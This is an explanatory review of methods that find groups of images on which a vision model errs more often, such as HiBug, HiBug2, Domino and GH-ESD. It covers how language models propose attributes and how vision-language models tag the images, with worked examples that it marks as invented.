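# Finding a vision model's systematic errors by testing attributes a language model proposes

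## Groups of images on which a model fails, and two ways to find them

Error slice discovery is the search for groups of images on which a vision model makes mistakes more often than it does overall. A vision model is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and outputs information about it, such as a label ("lipstick" or "no lipstick"), the position of a pedestrian, or the outline of a tumour. Developers mostly judge such a model by its accuracy, the share of images it gets right in a test set with known answers. Because accuracy is an average, it doesn't show whether the mistakes are scattered at random or concentrated in one kind of image. Concentrated mistakes are worse because they recur whenever that kind of image turns up.

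*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays relied on chest drains, the tubes that doctors typically insert as treatment. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain. Such patients may well not have been treated yet, and a missed collapse could kill them.

### The lipstick classifier

Chen, Li and Xu deliberately built a simpler case in *HiBug* (NeurIPS 2023). They trained a small standard network on 80,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to decide whether the person pictured wears lipstick. They biased the training photographs so that the model would rely on whether the face was male or female. The model was right about 91% of the time on a validation set of 10,000 photographs kept out of training. It was right 60% of the time on one group in that set, young white men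 with brown hair, a pensive expression, no beard and no makeup.

A little arithmetic explains how a gap of that size can hide. Let *D* be the whole set of images, *S* a group that makes up a share *p* of it, and *R* the rest. Writing *e* for the error rate,

*e(D) = p · e(S) + (1 − p) · e(R)*.

If the young men made up 1% of the photographs, their 40% error rate would contribute 0.4 of a percentage point to the model's 9% overall error rate. If the model got all of them wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 of a point, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

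Eyuboglu and colleagues group the causes of these failures into three types. A kind of image may be rare in the training data, as photographs taken at night often are. The right answer may be correlated in the training data with something else, such as gender or a chest drain, which the model learns instead. Or the people who labelled the training data may have made more mistakes on one kind of image than on others. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), the successor to HiBug, adds images that are inherently hard because the object is small, partly hidden or blurred by low resolution.

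### Slices and error slices

An attribute is a named property of an image, such as hair colour, and a value is one of the options it can take, such as blond. (HiBug2 and some other papers call values "tags".) A slice is the set of all images that share a value or a combination of values. "Blond" defines a slice, and "male, young, brown hair" defines a smaller one. An error slice is a slice on which the model under test, the vision model whose errors are in question, errs clearly more often than it does overall. Formally, *S* is an error slice if

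*e(S) − e(D) > τ*,

where *τ* is a margin that the investigator chooses. For the young men in the lipstick set the left-hand side is about 0.31.

Authors differ over both the margin and the comparison. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, ask only that the slice's error rate be far above that of the whole test set, and name no number. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare the slice with the images outside it, and in their experiments they require a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy. The two comparisons are easy to convert, since the equation above gives

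*e(S) − e(D) = (1 − p) · (e(S) − e(R))*.

A slice's error rate can be compared with the overall error rate or with the rate on the rest of the images. The two gaps are nearly equal for a small slice, but for a slice that holds half the images, the gap to the overall rate is only half the gap to the rest. A large slice therefore has to differ more from the rest to meet a fixed margin over the overall rate.

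The number of error slices is a poor measure of how bad a model is, because it also depends on the margin and on the size of the validation set. With no margin, so that any slice at or below average accuracy counted, Chen and colleagues found 238 error slices in the lipstick model. When they cut the validation set from 10,000 photographs to 500, the count for the same model fell to 49.

### Why images are harder than tables

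The search for slices began with data in tables, where it is much easier. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) used census records of some 30,000 people to test a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They scored it by log loss, a penalty that is zero for perfect predictions and 0.69 for giving everyone a 50% chance. The average loss was 0.35, which a developer might accept, but it varied with education: 0.33 for people who had stopped at a high-school diploma, 0.44 for those with a bachelor's degree, 0.49 with a master's and 0.56 with a doctorate. Finding these differences takes one line of code per group, because the table has an "Education" column to filter by.

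An image file stores a grid of colour values and doesn't record attributes such as whether the person has brown hair or looks pensive. Eyuboglu and colleagues call groups of images that share such an attribute "hidden" slices, because they are hard to extract from the raw images and the metadata doesn't mention them. CelebA is an exception because it comes with 40 labelled attributes, which is partly why researchers use it to test their methods. Without such labels, a developer can look through the model's mistakes by hand, but this is slow and prone to confirmation bias, since people tend to find the pattern they are looking for.

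Automated methods use other trained models to make up for the missing columns. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text in reply to text and has picked up a great deal of general knowledge from its training data. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image or a text, and similar items are meant to have embeddings that are close together. A vision-language model relates images to text. CLIP, the one that appears most often in this literature, has one network that computes embeddings for images and another that computes them for text. Its training moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. BLIP, another vision-language model, can also answer questions about an image, such as what colour the hair is. A vision-language model used to assign attribute values to images is called the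 tagger. It fills in the missing columns, and any mistakes it makes end up in them.

### Two orders of work

Researchers have combined these parts in two orders, which Chen, Zhao and Xu call "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice". The terms data-first and hypothesis-first describe the same two orders by where the search begins.

A data-first method starts from the images or the errors, groups them, and then names the groups. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, is typical. It computes an embedding for every image and clusters images with similar embeddings, correct labels and model predictions, so that similar mistakes end up together. It then looks for a phrase whose text embedding is close to the cluster. Applied to the lipstick model, such a search might find a cluster of faces on which the model misses visible lipstick. A person or a captioning program then has to work out what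 the faces have in common. Ideally, they would find that the faces are men's, but they could instead find a stage background that many of the images happen to share, or no common feature that a phrase can describe.

A hypothesis-first method names candidate attributes before anyone looks at where the errors fall. For the lipstick model, Chen, Li and Xu asked ChatGPT for attributes that describe human appearance, and worked with gender, age, hair colour, skin, emotion, beard and makeup. BLIP gave every photograph a value for each attribute. The method then computed the model's accuracy for every value and for combinations of values, so the slice with 60% accuracy was already described by its attribute values. A separate check measured how strongly the model's answers were associated with each value. It linked "female" to the answer "lipstick", the bias the researchers had planted.

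The main argument for the second order is that it produces groups people can understand. Chung and colleagues had already complained that the members of a cluster in tabular data can differ so much in their features that nobody can summarise them. For images, Chen, Li and Xu show a plot in which photographs with the same description (young white women with blonde hair, a serious expression and no makeup) are scattered across CLIP's embedding space, so no clustering by distance would group them together. This is a single plot, chosen by researchers presenting a rival method, but the complaint about incoherent clusters recurs often enough in later papers to deserve weight.

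The objection to a hypothesis-first search is that it can only test what is on its list. Chen, Li and Xu concede that the language model may neglect some kinds of attribute, and that failures tied to those may go unfound. In 2018 Chung and colleagues raised a similar objection to methods that depend on human experts to define the important groups, because practitioners do not know all the weak spots in advance. A language model makes the list longer and easier to compile, but the search still cannot test what the list omits. Clustering does not require anyone to name the groups in advance, so a cluster may contain a failure that nobody had thought of. The main question about either approach is therefore its coverage, the share of a model's real systematic failures that it can find.

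In practice, the two ways overlap. HiBug takes its attribute names from a language model but collects many of their values by asking BLIP questions about a sample of the images. HiBug2 goes further by showing a multimodal model pairs of images from the dataset and asking what distinguishes them. Both methods still choose their attributes before comparing error rates.

### From census tables to photographs

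Slice Finder, the system of Chung and colleagues, searched combinations of column values and used clustering only as a baseline. Images have no columns to combine, so researchers working with them turned to clustering. GEORGE (2020) clustered the model's own embeddings within each class, and Spotlight (2022) looked for dense regions of high error. Neither could describe in words the groups it found. Domino, also from 2022, added descriptions and introduced a benchmark of 1,235 test cases, each a model with a known weak slice. HiBug later used that benchmark in its own tests.

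By 2023, vision-language models could tag images well enough for researchers to return to the older, column-based approach. Zhang and colleagues combined attributes from a predefined set into sentences and tested classifiers on those sentences instead of photographs. Later that year, HiBug used a language model to write the list of attributes. HiBug2 (2025) added attributes of the background and of the whole image, such as lighting, and sped up the search through combinations of attributes. GH-ESD (2025) extends the approach to object detection and segmentation, where the model must locate or outline objects and one image may contain both a success and a failure. Its hypotheses concern relations between objects and their surroundings, and it tests them statistically against the errors on individual objects.

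In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that both approaches may miss the true source of an error, because their explanations come from an outside model, such as CLIP or a captioner, that has no access to how the tested model reached its answer. They still cluster errors, but by the concepts that the tested model itself got wrong. This works only for concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts ("dark skin", "asymmetry") and then predict the label from those concepts. Most vision models in use are not built this way.

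Researchers continue to publish data-first work in medical imaging, where labels for patient groups are often missing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) clusters X-rays by their frequency profile, roughly how much fine and coarse detail each contains. This property is unlikely to be the first suggested when one asks for attributes of a chest X-ray. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) acknowledges that clustering finds groups on which models differ, but warns that the groups may mean nothing to a clinician.

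### Predicting errors and causing them

Both methods find properties that correlate with a model's errors, but neither establishes why the model fails. A property can correlate with errors merely because it often occurs with the real cause.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three commercial gender classifiers did far worse on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, in a test set of portraits of parliamentarians from Africa and Europe. "Dark-skinned, female" was therefore an error slice. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues took a close copy of that test set and digitally lightened the skin in the photographs, changing nothing else. This corrected the classification of only five or nine of the 212 dark-skinned women, depending on the lightening technique. Short hair seemed a more likely cause,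 since 29 of the 33 misclassified dark-skinned women (88%) had it, compared with 72% of all the dark-skinned women in the set. But when Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the hair out of the pictures, a gap remained, with accuracy in one version of 66% for dark-skinned women and 81% for light-skinned women. They had to run that test on their own classifiers, because the commercial service could not work on cropped faces. The test therefore shows that a gap can exist without hair, but it is weaker evidence about what the commercial system was using.

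Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about hair. They trained two gender classifiers and saw the familiar error pattern on the parliamentary portraits. They then tested both classifiers on synthetic faces in matched sets of eight, which varied skin tone, hair length and gender and kept other features roughly constant. On these faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, while hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and gender had substantial effects. Hair length and skin colour had been correlated in the portraits, so recording only skin colour and gender made the effect of hair look like an effect of skin colour. The synthetic faces have flaws too. The image generator sometimes added earrings when it turned a man into a woman, and nobody had annotated earrings.

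The original slice is still real, since the systems did fail dark-skinned women more often in those photographs. But the reason for the failures matters when a developer wants to repair the model. A developer who had only the portraits would add pictures of dark-skinned women to the training set. Based on the matched faces, Balakrishnan and colleagues would instead add long-haired men and short-haired women of all races.

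## Asking a language model for attributes and their values

A hypothesis-first search begins with a list of attributes and a list of the values each attribute can take. A flaw in either list can ruin the search. If the attributes had not included hair length, nobody could have linked the gender classifiers' errors to it. Listing its values as "short", "curly" and "brown" would have been almost as useless, because "curly" and "brown" are not lengths.

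### HiBug's single question

HiBug requires the user to turn each new task into a question for a language model, but the steps after that are meant to run automatically. For the lipstick classifier, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT, "Can you list some attributes to describe human appearance?" The question doesn't mention lipstick or errors.

ChatGPT's published reply contains ten attributes with several possible values, such as hair colour, nose shape, age and height, and ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person wears glasses or has tattoos. Chen and colleagues asked similar questions for two other tasks, and some of the suggested attributes suited the images poorly. For photographs of retail products, ChatGPT suggested "price range", which a photograph seldom shows. For ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it suggested background and lighting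 but also "body type", and all ten yes-or-no attributes were animal parts, such as antlers, fins and tusks, although some of the pictures show vehicles. Poorly suited attributes mostly waste time, because an attribute with the same value on nearly every image cannot separate good results from bad.

People also seem to have edited the lists. The slices that Chen and colleagues report use the attributes "emotion", "with human" and "coarse class", none of which is on ChatGPT's published lists. Either ChatGPT supplied them in another reply or a person added them, which HiBug's interface allows. The two rare cases that HiBug reported for the lipstick model were "sad" and "pensive" faces, so if a person added "emotion", that finding shouldn't be credited to ChatGPT.

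### Why the values come from images

ChatGPT can suggest values as well as attributes, but in HiBug it has no access to the photographs, so its suggestions may not fit them. It might offer "purple" as a hair colour when the dataset has no purple-haired people, which does little harm. Omitting a value that does occur is worse, because the tagger must then give those images some other value. For example, HiBug reported failures on retail products with the layout "placed scattered", which someone listing layouts from general knowledge could easily omit after thinking of rows and stacks.

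Chen and colleagues therefore get the values by asking BLIP, the vision-language model, about the images. The questions follow a template, such as "What is the hair colour of the person in the image?" Asking about every image would take too long, so HiBug clusters the images by their BLIP embeddings and picks representative ones. BLIP answers the question for each representative, and the different answers become the attribute's list of values. Chen and colleagues reason that similar images tend to have similar values, so a few images should be enough to find "male" and "female".

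The shortcut works best for common values. If one photograph in a thousand shows a person with an eyepatch, it may be grouped with ordinary faces and never be chosen to represent the cluster. Yet rare kinds of image are one of the main causes of systematic errors. BLIP's answers are also free-form, so it may describe one child as "young" and another as "12", and HiBug has no step that reconciles the two.

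### Contrasts and difficulties in HiBug2

For HiBug2, Chen and colleagues interviewed engineers and studied the common errors of image classifiers and object detectors. They concluded that the earlier lists of attributes focused too much on the main object. HiBug2 sorts attributes into three groups: the main object (its shape or colour), the background (the setting and any distracting objects) and the image as a whole (resolution, noise, lighting). It still queries a GPT model directly, but adds two narrower kinds of query, one for each broad cause of error.

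The first is aimed at errors that come from the make-up of the data, such as rare cases and misleading correlations. The model receives the three lists of attributes and two photographs with the same kind of main object, and is asked to add attributes on which the photographs differ. Given one teddy bear in a child's arms and another alone on a lawn, it might add "is person presented" and "is indoor". The names are stilted because every yes-or-no attribute must begin with "is". Further pairs yield more attributes. Unlike asking in the abstract, comparing images avoids attributes that never vary in the dataset and so cannot define a useful slice.

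The other kind of query asks directly what makes the task hard. For a classifier, the language model must name attributes that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. White fur is one such attribute for teddy bears, and HiBug2 later found that one classifier confused white teddy bears with polar bears. For object detection and pose estimation (locating a person's joints), the queries ask which features might hide the object or make it hard to locate.

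HiBug2 then builds the values in stages, starting with the language model where HiBug started with the images. The instructions for this first list are detailed:

- Each attribute needs at least two values, and any common image of the object should fit one of them.
- Values must not repeat each other, so "big" and "large" cannot both appear.
- Where the possibilities are endless, the model should group them, for instance as "indoor" and "outdoor".
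- Values must suit the object. A fish may have "coral reef" as its background but not "sky".

This draft determines how fine the distinctions will be. Before tagging the whole dataset, HiBug2 goes through part of the validation set and adds any values missing from the draft.

The instructions require "not visible" as a value for any attribute that concerns a background object or one part of the main object, since these may be out of view. "Clothes fit", for example, can be tight, loose, fitted or not visible. Without "not visible", an image of a swimmer with only her head above the water would still receive one of the other three values and end up in a slice where it doesn't belong.

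Chen and colleagues also check the output. During proposal, they have the model review its attributes for overlaps and for any that do not suit the object. They include worked examples in the prompts, which they say improved the results considerably. During tagging, a set of rules confirms that every attribute and value in the output is on the agreed list. They report "minimal issues" with correctness but give no count. The rules will catch any misspelt or invented value, but catching two attributes with different names and the same meaning depends on the model's review.

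Chen and colleagues are less worried about attributes that only look irrelevant. In their tests, BLIP, used as a classifier, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included something man-made, such as a zoo's iron fence, even though "Is man-made object presented" seems an odd thing to ask about a bear. They argue that nobody can judge an attribute's usefulness before seeing the error rates, which is a good reason to propose many attributes and drop the unhelpful ones later.

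### Two lists for pose estimation

Chen and colleagues published the lists that HiBug and HiBug2 produced for a pose estimation task. Part of the dataset comes from hospitals, where the software checks whether patients are doing their rehabilitation exercises correctly. The table shows all ten of HiBug's attributes and a selection of HiBug2's.

| | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attributes | 10 | 46 |
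| Body position | posture | pose, leg position, limb visibility, is partially occluded, is on all fours |
| Appearance | hair colour, eye colour, skin tone, age, height, clothing, accessories, facial expression | clothes colour, clothes type, clothes fit, facial expression |
| Background | surroundings | indoor lighting, clutter, other people, similarity in colour to the person |
| Whole image | none | resolution, blur, contrast, camera angle |
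| Some of the values | age: young, teens, 12; height: 1 foot, 5'8, 3 feet | limb visibility: both arms visible, one arm visible; indoor lighting: bright, dim, natural |

HiBug's list is better suited to describing a person's appearance than to finding a pose model's errors. Eye colour is unlikely to affect how well a model locates a knee, but a hidden arm or poor lighting could easily matter. When Chen and colleagues tested four pose models, the common errors involved people who were lying down, wearing black clothes or crossing their legs. HiBug's "posture" attribute could have captured lying down, but the list covered only the type of clothing, not its colour, and had no attribute for the position of the legs.

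The values differ as much as the attributes do. HiBug's values for "age" include a broad word, a narrower one and an exact number. Its values for skin tone include "light and dark", "gray" and "Asian", which mix shades with ethnicity. "Accessories" has the values "no", "yes" and "earrings", so a person with earrings fits both "yes" and "earrings".

HiBug2's list also has faults, some of which break HiBug2's own rules. It includes both "is sitting" and a "pose" attribute with the value "sitting". Crossed legs appear under both "leg position" and "is leg crossing". "Overall color temperature" and "overall tone" have the same three values (warm, neutral and cool). The list also has no attribute for age, which is surprising for a hospital application.

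Both lists come from the developers of HiBug2, who had a stake in the comparison, although two of the three had also built HiBug. More recent work suggests that HiBug's faults are partly due to when it was built. *GH-ESD* describes how a team at Apple used ChatGPT to make a new HiBug-style list for object detection. It has 26 attributes and mostly tidy values, such as "not occluded", "partially occluded" and "heavily occluded". However, the list is still redundant, with four attributes for how much of the object can be seen: object visibility, occlusion level, object truncation and partial visibility.

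### How overlapping values split a slice

Overlapping values hide errors by dividing similar images between several slices. Suppose a pose model errs on 10% of images overall but on 40% of the 120 images that show teenagers, which makes 48 errors. The tagger has to choose between "young", "teens" and "12". It labels 60 of the teenagers "young", 40 "teens" and 20 "12", with the errors spread evenly. It also gives the label "young" to 140 adults in their twenties, on whom the model errs at the ordinary rate of 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

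| Value | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| young | 200 | 24 + 14 = 38 | 19% |
| teens | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 12 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All teenagers | 120 | 48 | 40% |

In HiBug2, Chen and colleagues count a slice as an error slice if performance on it is at least about 20 percentage points worse than overall. Performance on the "young" slice is only slightly worse than overall, so half of the teenagers' errors go undetected. The other half appear as two separate findings, although the model has one problem.

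The loss grows when the search combines attributes. HiBug2 discards any slice with fewer than ten images. If a fifth of the teenagers were photographed in dim light, a single "teenager" value would give a slice of 24 dim-light images. With separate values, "teens in dim light" would have eight images and "12 in dim light" four, so the search would drop both.

Two attributes that mean the same thing inflate the number of findings. If "is sitting: yes" and "pose: sitting" pick out the same images, then every failure that involves sitting can appear twice, once under each attribute, with all other values the same. HiBug2 reported 11,357 error slices for the smallest of the four pose models, and some of those must be repeats.

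Slices that share a value may reflect a shared weakness even when they aren't duplicates. Chen and colleagues retrained a bear classifier on 20 extra images of sitting white teddy bears, one of its error slices. Its accuracy also rose, from 84.0% to 86.2%, on error slices that shared only the colour or only the pose. They concluded that error slices with different descriptions may not be distinct bugs. The gain is small and comes from a single trial, but the conclusion is hard to dispute when the descriptions overlap so much.

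### Sentences in place of attribute–value pairs

*GH-ESD*, from a team at Apple, replaces attribute–value pairs with short descriptions in ordinary language, such as "bicycle lying on the ground" or "bicycle at night". One set of these candidates comes from the language model's general knowledge and another from descriptions of images in the dataset.

To get the first set, the team tells the language model to act as an expert in how vision systems fail. They describe the task and ask for every reason a vision model might fail at it. They also suggest factors to consider, including the object and its interactions, the background, image quality, the environment and camera conditions. Under each factor, the language model lists failure patterns, each with a title, an explanation and some phrases to follow up.

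The language model must also label each phrase as "search" or "cluster". A "search" phrase, such as "a white cat", is specific enough to look for directly and becomes a hypothesis unchanged. A "cluster" phrase, such as "cat colors", names a range of possibilities and later guides the descriptions of the dataset's images. The labels separate broad attributes from specific conditions, which HiBug did not keep apart in its list of values for "age". The prompt also forbids duplicates and tells the model to review its answer at least three times before replying.

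For object detection, the task description also includes a question about the situations in which the model under test might miss the object, mistake something else for it, or give it the wrong class. For segmentation, it includes further questions about inaccurate boundaries, incomplete outlines, objects split into pieces and neighbouring objects merged into one. HiBug's question about human appearance, by contrast, would have been the same for any task that involved people.

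A sentence can express a relation between two things that attribute–value pairs can lose. The closest pairs to "bicycle partially occluded by a person" might be "object: bicycle", "is partially occluded: yes" and "is containing other people: yes", but these also fit a bicycle behind a parked car with a pedestrian across the street. Similarly, "a dumpster that looks like a truck" describes a resemblance that no list of the dumpster's colours and sizes fully captures.

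The team compared the two formats on a test set in which experts had described 21 kinds of detection failure. The sentence-based method reported 102 slices, of which 74% matched one of the experts' failures. Together they covered 90% of those failures. HiBug2 reported 3,666 slices from single values and combinations of up to three; 36% matched, covering 71% of the failures. The shorter output is easier to read. The size of the sentence-based method's advantage in matching and coverage is less certain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches and had also written hypotheses for that method. The experts had also described their failures in phrases much like the method's own, which should make those matches easier to find.

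Sentences also have drawbacks. An attribute such as lighting sorts all the images into groups, so a developer can compare bright scenes with dim ones and check whether every image fits a group. "Bicycle at night" picks out one group and leaves the other images undivided. A search can also combine attribute values in ways that nobody wrote down, whereas a sentence tests only the condition it states. Tagging images with sentences also takes more questions. HiBug2 obtains all the attributes of an image in one query, so 10,000 images need 10,000 queries. A hundred sentences about the same images would need a million yes-or-no answers, or more when an image contains several objects.

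Wording remains a problem in either format. One of the successful hypotheses in *GH-ESD* was "Cars that are more than 30% obscured", but neither a person nor a model could consistently judge by eye whether a car passes that threshold.

### Making a list for a new task

Suppose a developer has a model that decides from street photographs whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet. A prompt that follows HiBug2's approach might read:

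> A vision model classifies photographs of cyclists as "helmet" or "no helmet". List visual attributes that could lead it to the wrong answer. Group them under the cyclist, the background and the whole image. Include anything that could make a bare head look like a helmet or make a helmet hard to see. Give each attribute at least two values that do not overlap and together cover every photograph. Add "not visible" as a value where the feature may be out of view.

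The first two columns below show a made-up reply that breaks several of the prompt's rules, as real replies do. The last column shows a repair.

| Attribute | Values in the reply | Problem | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwear | helmet, cap, hood, none | "Helmet" is the answer itself | Soft headwear: none, cap, hood, headscarf, other, not visible |
| Hair | long, dark, curly, bald | Mixes length, colour and texture | Hair colour: dark, light, grey, no hair, not visible |
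| Age | child, young, teenager, adult | "Young" overlaps with the others | Age group: child, teenager, adult, not visible |
| Speed | slow, fast | A still photograph doesn't show it | Is the cyclist blurred by motion: yes, no |
| Lighting | sunny, night, backlit | Mixes weather, time and direction | Time of day: daylight, dusk or dawn, night. Is the cyclist backlit: yes, no |
| Background | trees, road, busy | Mixes objects with an impression | Behind the head: sky, foliage, building, vehicle, other |
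| Head partly hidden | yes, no | None | Unchanged |

The first repair, excluding attributes that contain the right answer, is the easiest to overlook. Such an attribute divides the images by class, so the resulting "slice" shows only that the model is worse at one class than the other. HiBug's attribute list for lipstick nearly had this problem because it included "makeup", and lipstick is makeup.

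Splitting "lighting" into two attributes also makes the search more informative. With the original values, the tagger could label a cyclist against a low sun either "sunny" or "backlit", and that choice would decide which slice got the error. The cleaned version records both. The developer could also have added hair length and texture as attributes, but expects colour to matter more because dark hair can look like a dark helmet. This is a guess, and leaving out any attribute narrows what the search can find.

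The developer would next check the list against photographs. One might show a cyclist with a helmet hanging from the handlebars, and another a cyclist with no helmet anywhere. That contrast suggests a new attribute, "is a helmet visible away from the head", which in sentence form would be "a bareheaded cyclist with a helmet hanging from the handlebars". Once someone has thought of a relation, they can often turn it into a yes-or-no attribute, so the choice of format matters less than it did when the list was blank.

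### How much the list depends on the model, the wording and the run

There is little direct evidence on how much the list would change if the language model were asked again. HiBug and HiBug2 present one list per task and do not measure how it varies. *GH-ESD* comes closest to a test, because the Apple team generated hypotheses with three different language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used NICO++, a collection of photographs of animals, plants and vehicles in different settings, and trained the model under test to associate certain subjects with certain settings. For each known failure, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked images belonged to it. The share was 69%, 68% and 67% for the three language models, and the team concluded that the choice of language model hardly matters.

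That conclusion is too strong. The figures measure the end result, and three different lists could produce the same result if each contained the few hypotheses that mattered. The task description had also supplied those hypotheses, since it named all six settings in the dataset: dim lighting, outdoor, grass, rock, autumn and water. A developer with a new dataset doesn't usually know which settings to name.

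Showing images to a model changes the attributes it proposes. In *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) asked seven vision-language models what 30 animal breeds and eight kinds of food are like in general. They compared replies to the name alone with replies to a photograph that the model had recognised correctly. With a photograph, the share of physical terms among the most frequent descriptions of animals rose from 17% to 33% on average, though not in every model. This shift is useful to someone looking for visual attributes, so it supports HiBug2's decision to show images.

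The choice of photograph also mattered. Wang and colleagues compared close views of the subject with views that showed it in a wider scene. The descriptions differed significantly in 41% of the model and breed combinations and 71% of the model and food combinations, even though the questions were about the breed or food in general. The differences were larger when the questions were about the image itself, as HiBug2's are. HiBug2's list therefore probably depends on which pairs of images are drawn, and a developer would need to show many pairs to average out this effect. Wang and colleagues used five wordings and repeated each five times, but they pooled the replies, so we can't tell from their results how much the replies varied with the wording or between repetitions.

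The best available figures for those two factors come from a different kind of list. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repetitions of each. The choice of model accounted for 51% of the variation in the number of ideas, chance differences between repetitions for 34%, and the wording of the prompt for 4%. Wording accounted for 36% of the variation in the ideas' originality, and repetition for 11%.

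Asking for uses for a bottle is like asking for attributes of a photograph in that both requests call for an open-ended list with no fixed length. The tasks still differ, and the prompts in the experiment encouraged inventiveness. If attribute lists behave similarly, a developer who asks once may get a short list by chance, and asking again or using another model will lengthen it more than rewording the question will. Rewording might still bring in less obvious attributes. Merging several replies is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the developer with near-duplicates to remove and more values to tag and test.

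Measuring the variation would not be difficult. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) describes generating each list of software engineering categories five times and recording the range of its agreement with a human-made list. A developer could do the same with attributes and also check whether the worst error slices stay the same from one list to the next.

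## Tagging the images with a vision-language model

Once a developer has a list of attributes and values, every image needs a value for each attribute. A wrong tag puts an image in the wrong slice, which distorts that slice's measured error rate.

Researchers tag an image by matching it against a text for each value, asking a model one question that covers all the attributes, or asking a yes-or-no question about one description at a time.

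### Matching an image against a text for each value

The first step in matching images to values is to write each value as a short text, such as "a photo of a person with blond hair". CLIP or BLIP then scores how well an image fits each text, and the image gets the value with the highest score. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples of the new values. In HiBug, Chen and colleagues used BLIP both to collect the values and to match images to them.

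Suppose the values for hair colour are blond, brown, black and grey, and the photograph shows a bald man. CLIP compares the embedding of the image with the embedding of each text and gives a similarity. To turn the similarities into percentages, the software multiplies each by about 100, takes the exponential and divides by the total. (The similarities below are invented.)

| Value | Similarity | Share with four values | Share after adding "bald" |
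|---|---|---|---|
| blond | 0.21 | 3% | 0.2% |
| brown | 0.23 | 24% | 2% |
| black | 0.22 | 9% | 0.6% |
| grey | 0.24 | 64% | 5% |
| bald | 0.27 | – | 93% |

With four values, the vision-language model tags the man as "grey". The 64% is the score for "grey" relative to the other three texts, so it doesn't show that "grey" is true, and all four could be false.

The wording of the texts matters too. The HiBug-style list in *GH-ESD* includes the template "A #1 ball with metal material", where "#1" stands for the value. For the value "glass", this would produce "a glass ball with metal material". That text names two materials and describes a ball, so it is a poor test of what a car is made of.

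Negative wording is especially risky. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that CLIP ignores negation completely. CLIP got the negated version of an attribute right only where it got the plain version wrong, so its accuracies on the two versions added up to about 100%. HiBug2's "not visible" value would therefore work badly with CLIP. "A person whose hair is not visible" could match photographs where the hair is clearly visible. A positive description, such as "a person wearing a hood", is safer.

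### One question for all attributes

HiBug2 sends each image, along with the full list of attributes and values, to a GPT-4 model that accepts images. The model returns one value for every attribute in a single reply. For a photograph of a van, the output included "object color: white", "is object damaged: no", "object visibility: fully visible" and "background clutter: high".

Unlike CLIP, a model that answers questions can tag an attribute as "not visible". However, its reply doesn't show which tags were borderline. A van half in shade is tagged "bright" or "dim" with no sign that it was harder to classify than a van in full sun.

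Chen and colleagues do not report how often HiBug2's tags are right. They write that GPT-4 generally performs well and that a few wrong tags rarely change a slice's average. The claim about averages is more convincing for a slice of 500 images than for a slice of ten, the smallest HiBug2 keeps.

### A yes-or-no question with a graded score

*GH-ESD*, from Apple, tests one description at a time. The tagger receives the image, the coordinates of a region and a description such as "faces partially hidden by objects". It is prompted to answer "yes" if the region matches the description and "no" otherwise.

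Before a model of this kind produces a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word it could produce next. The team takes the logits for "yes" and "no" and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

*c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))*

Here *z_yes* and *z_no* are the two logits. Dividing the top and bottom by *exp(z_yes)* shows that only the gap between them matters:

*c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))*.

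Three faces with invented logits show what the score adds to the plain answer.

| Face | z_yes | z_no | Score c | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a surgical mask | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | yes |
| Chin behind a cup | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.55 | yes |
| Fully visible | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.05 | no |

The mask and the cup get the same plain answer but different scores, so the team can rank them and test whether errors become more common as the score rises.

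The team also tried two other ways of getting an answer from the tagger. On part of their benchmark, the yes-or-no score achieved a mean average precision (a measure of how well a ranking puts the right items first) of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when they asked the model to state a number and 0.18 when they let it answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The last comparison is a little unfair, because three possible answers leave many images tied and the measure penalises ties. The result for stated numbers is more informative, since numbers can rank images too.

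The score discards the logits of all other words, so it can't show whether another answer, such as "unclear", was more probable. It also mixes the model's confidence that an attribute is present with the degree to which it is present. A sharp photograph of a face with a slightly covered chin and a blurred photograph of a face that may be half covered could both score 0.6. The team interprets a higher score as a stronger match to the description, but the photograph may only be clearer.

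### Which attributes taggers get right

CLIP dates from 2021, and its figures are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers have examined its tags in unusual detail. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier evaluation in which CLIP recognised gender, age and skin colour well in CelebA's portraits, but less well for pedestrians in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes where people may be poorly lit, partly hidden or in complicated poses.

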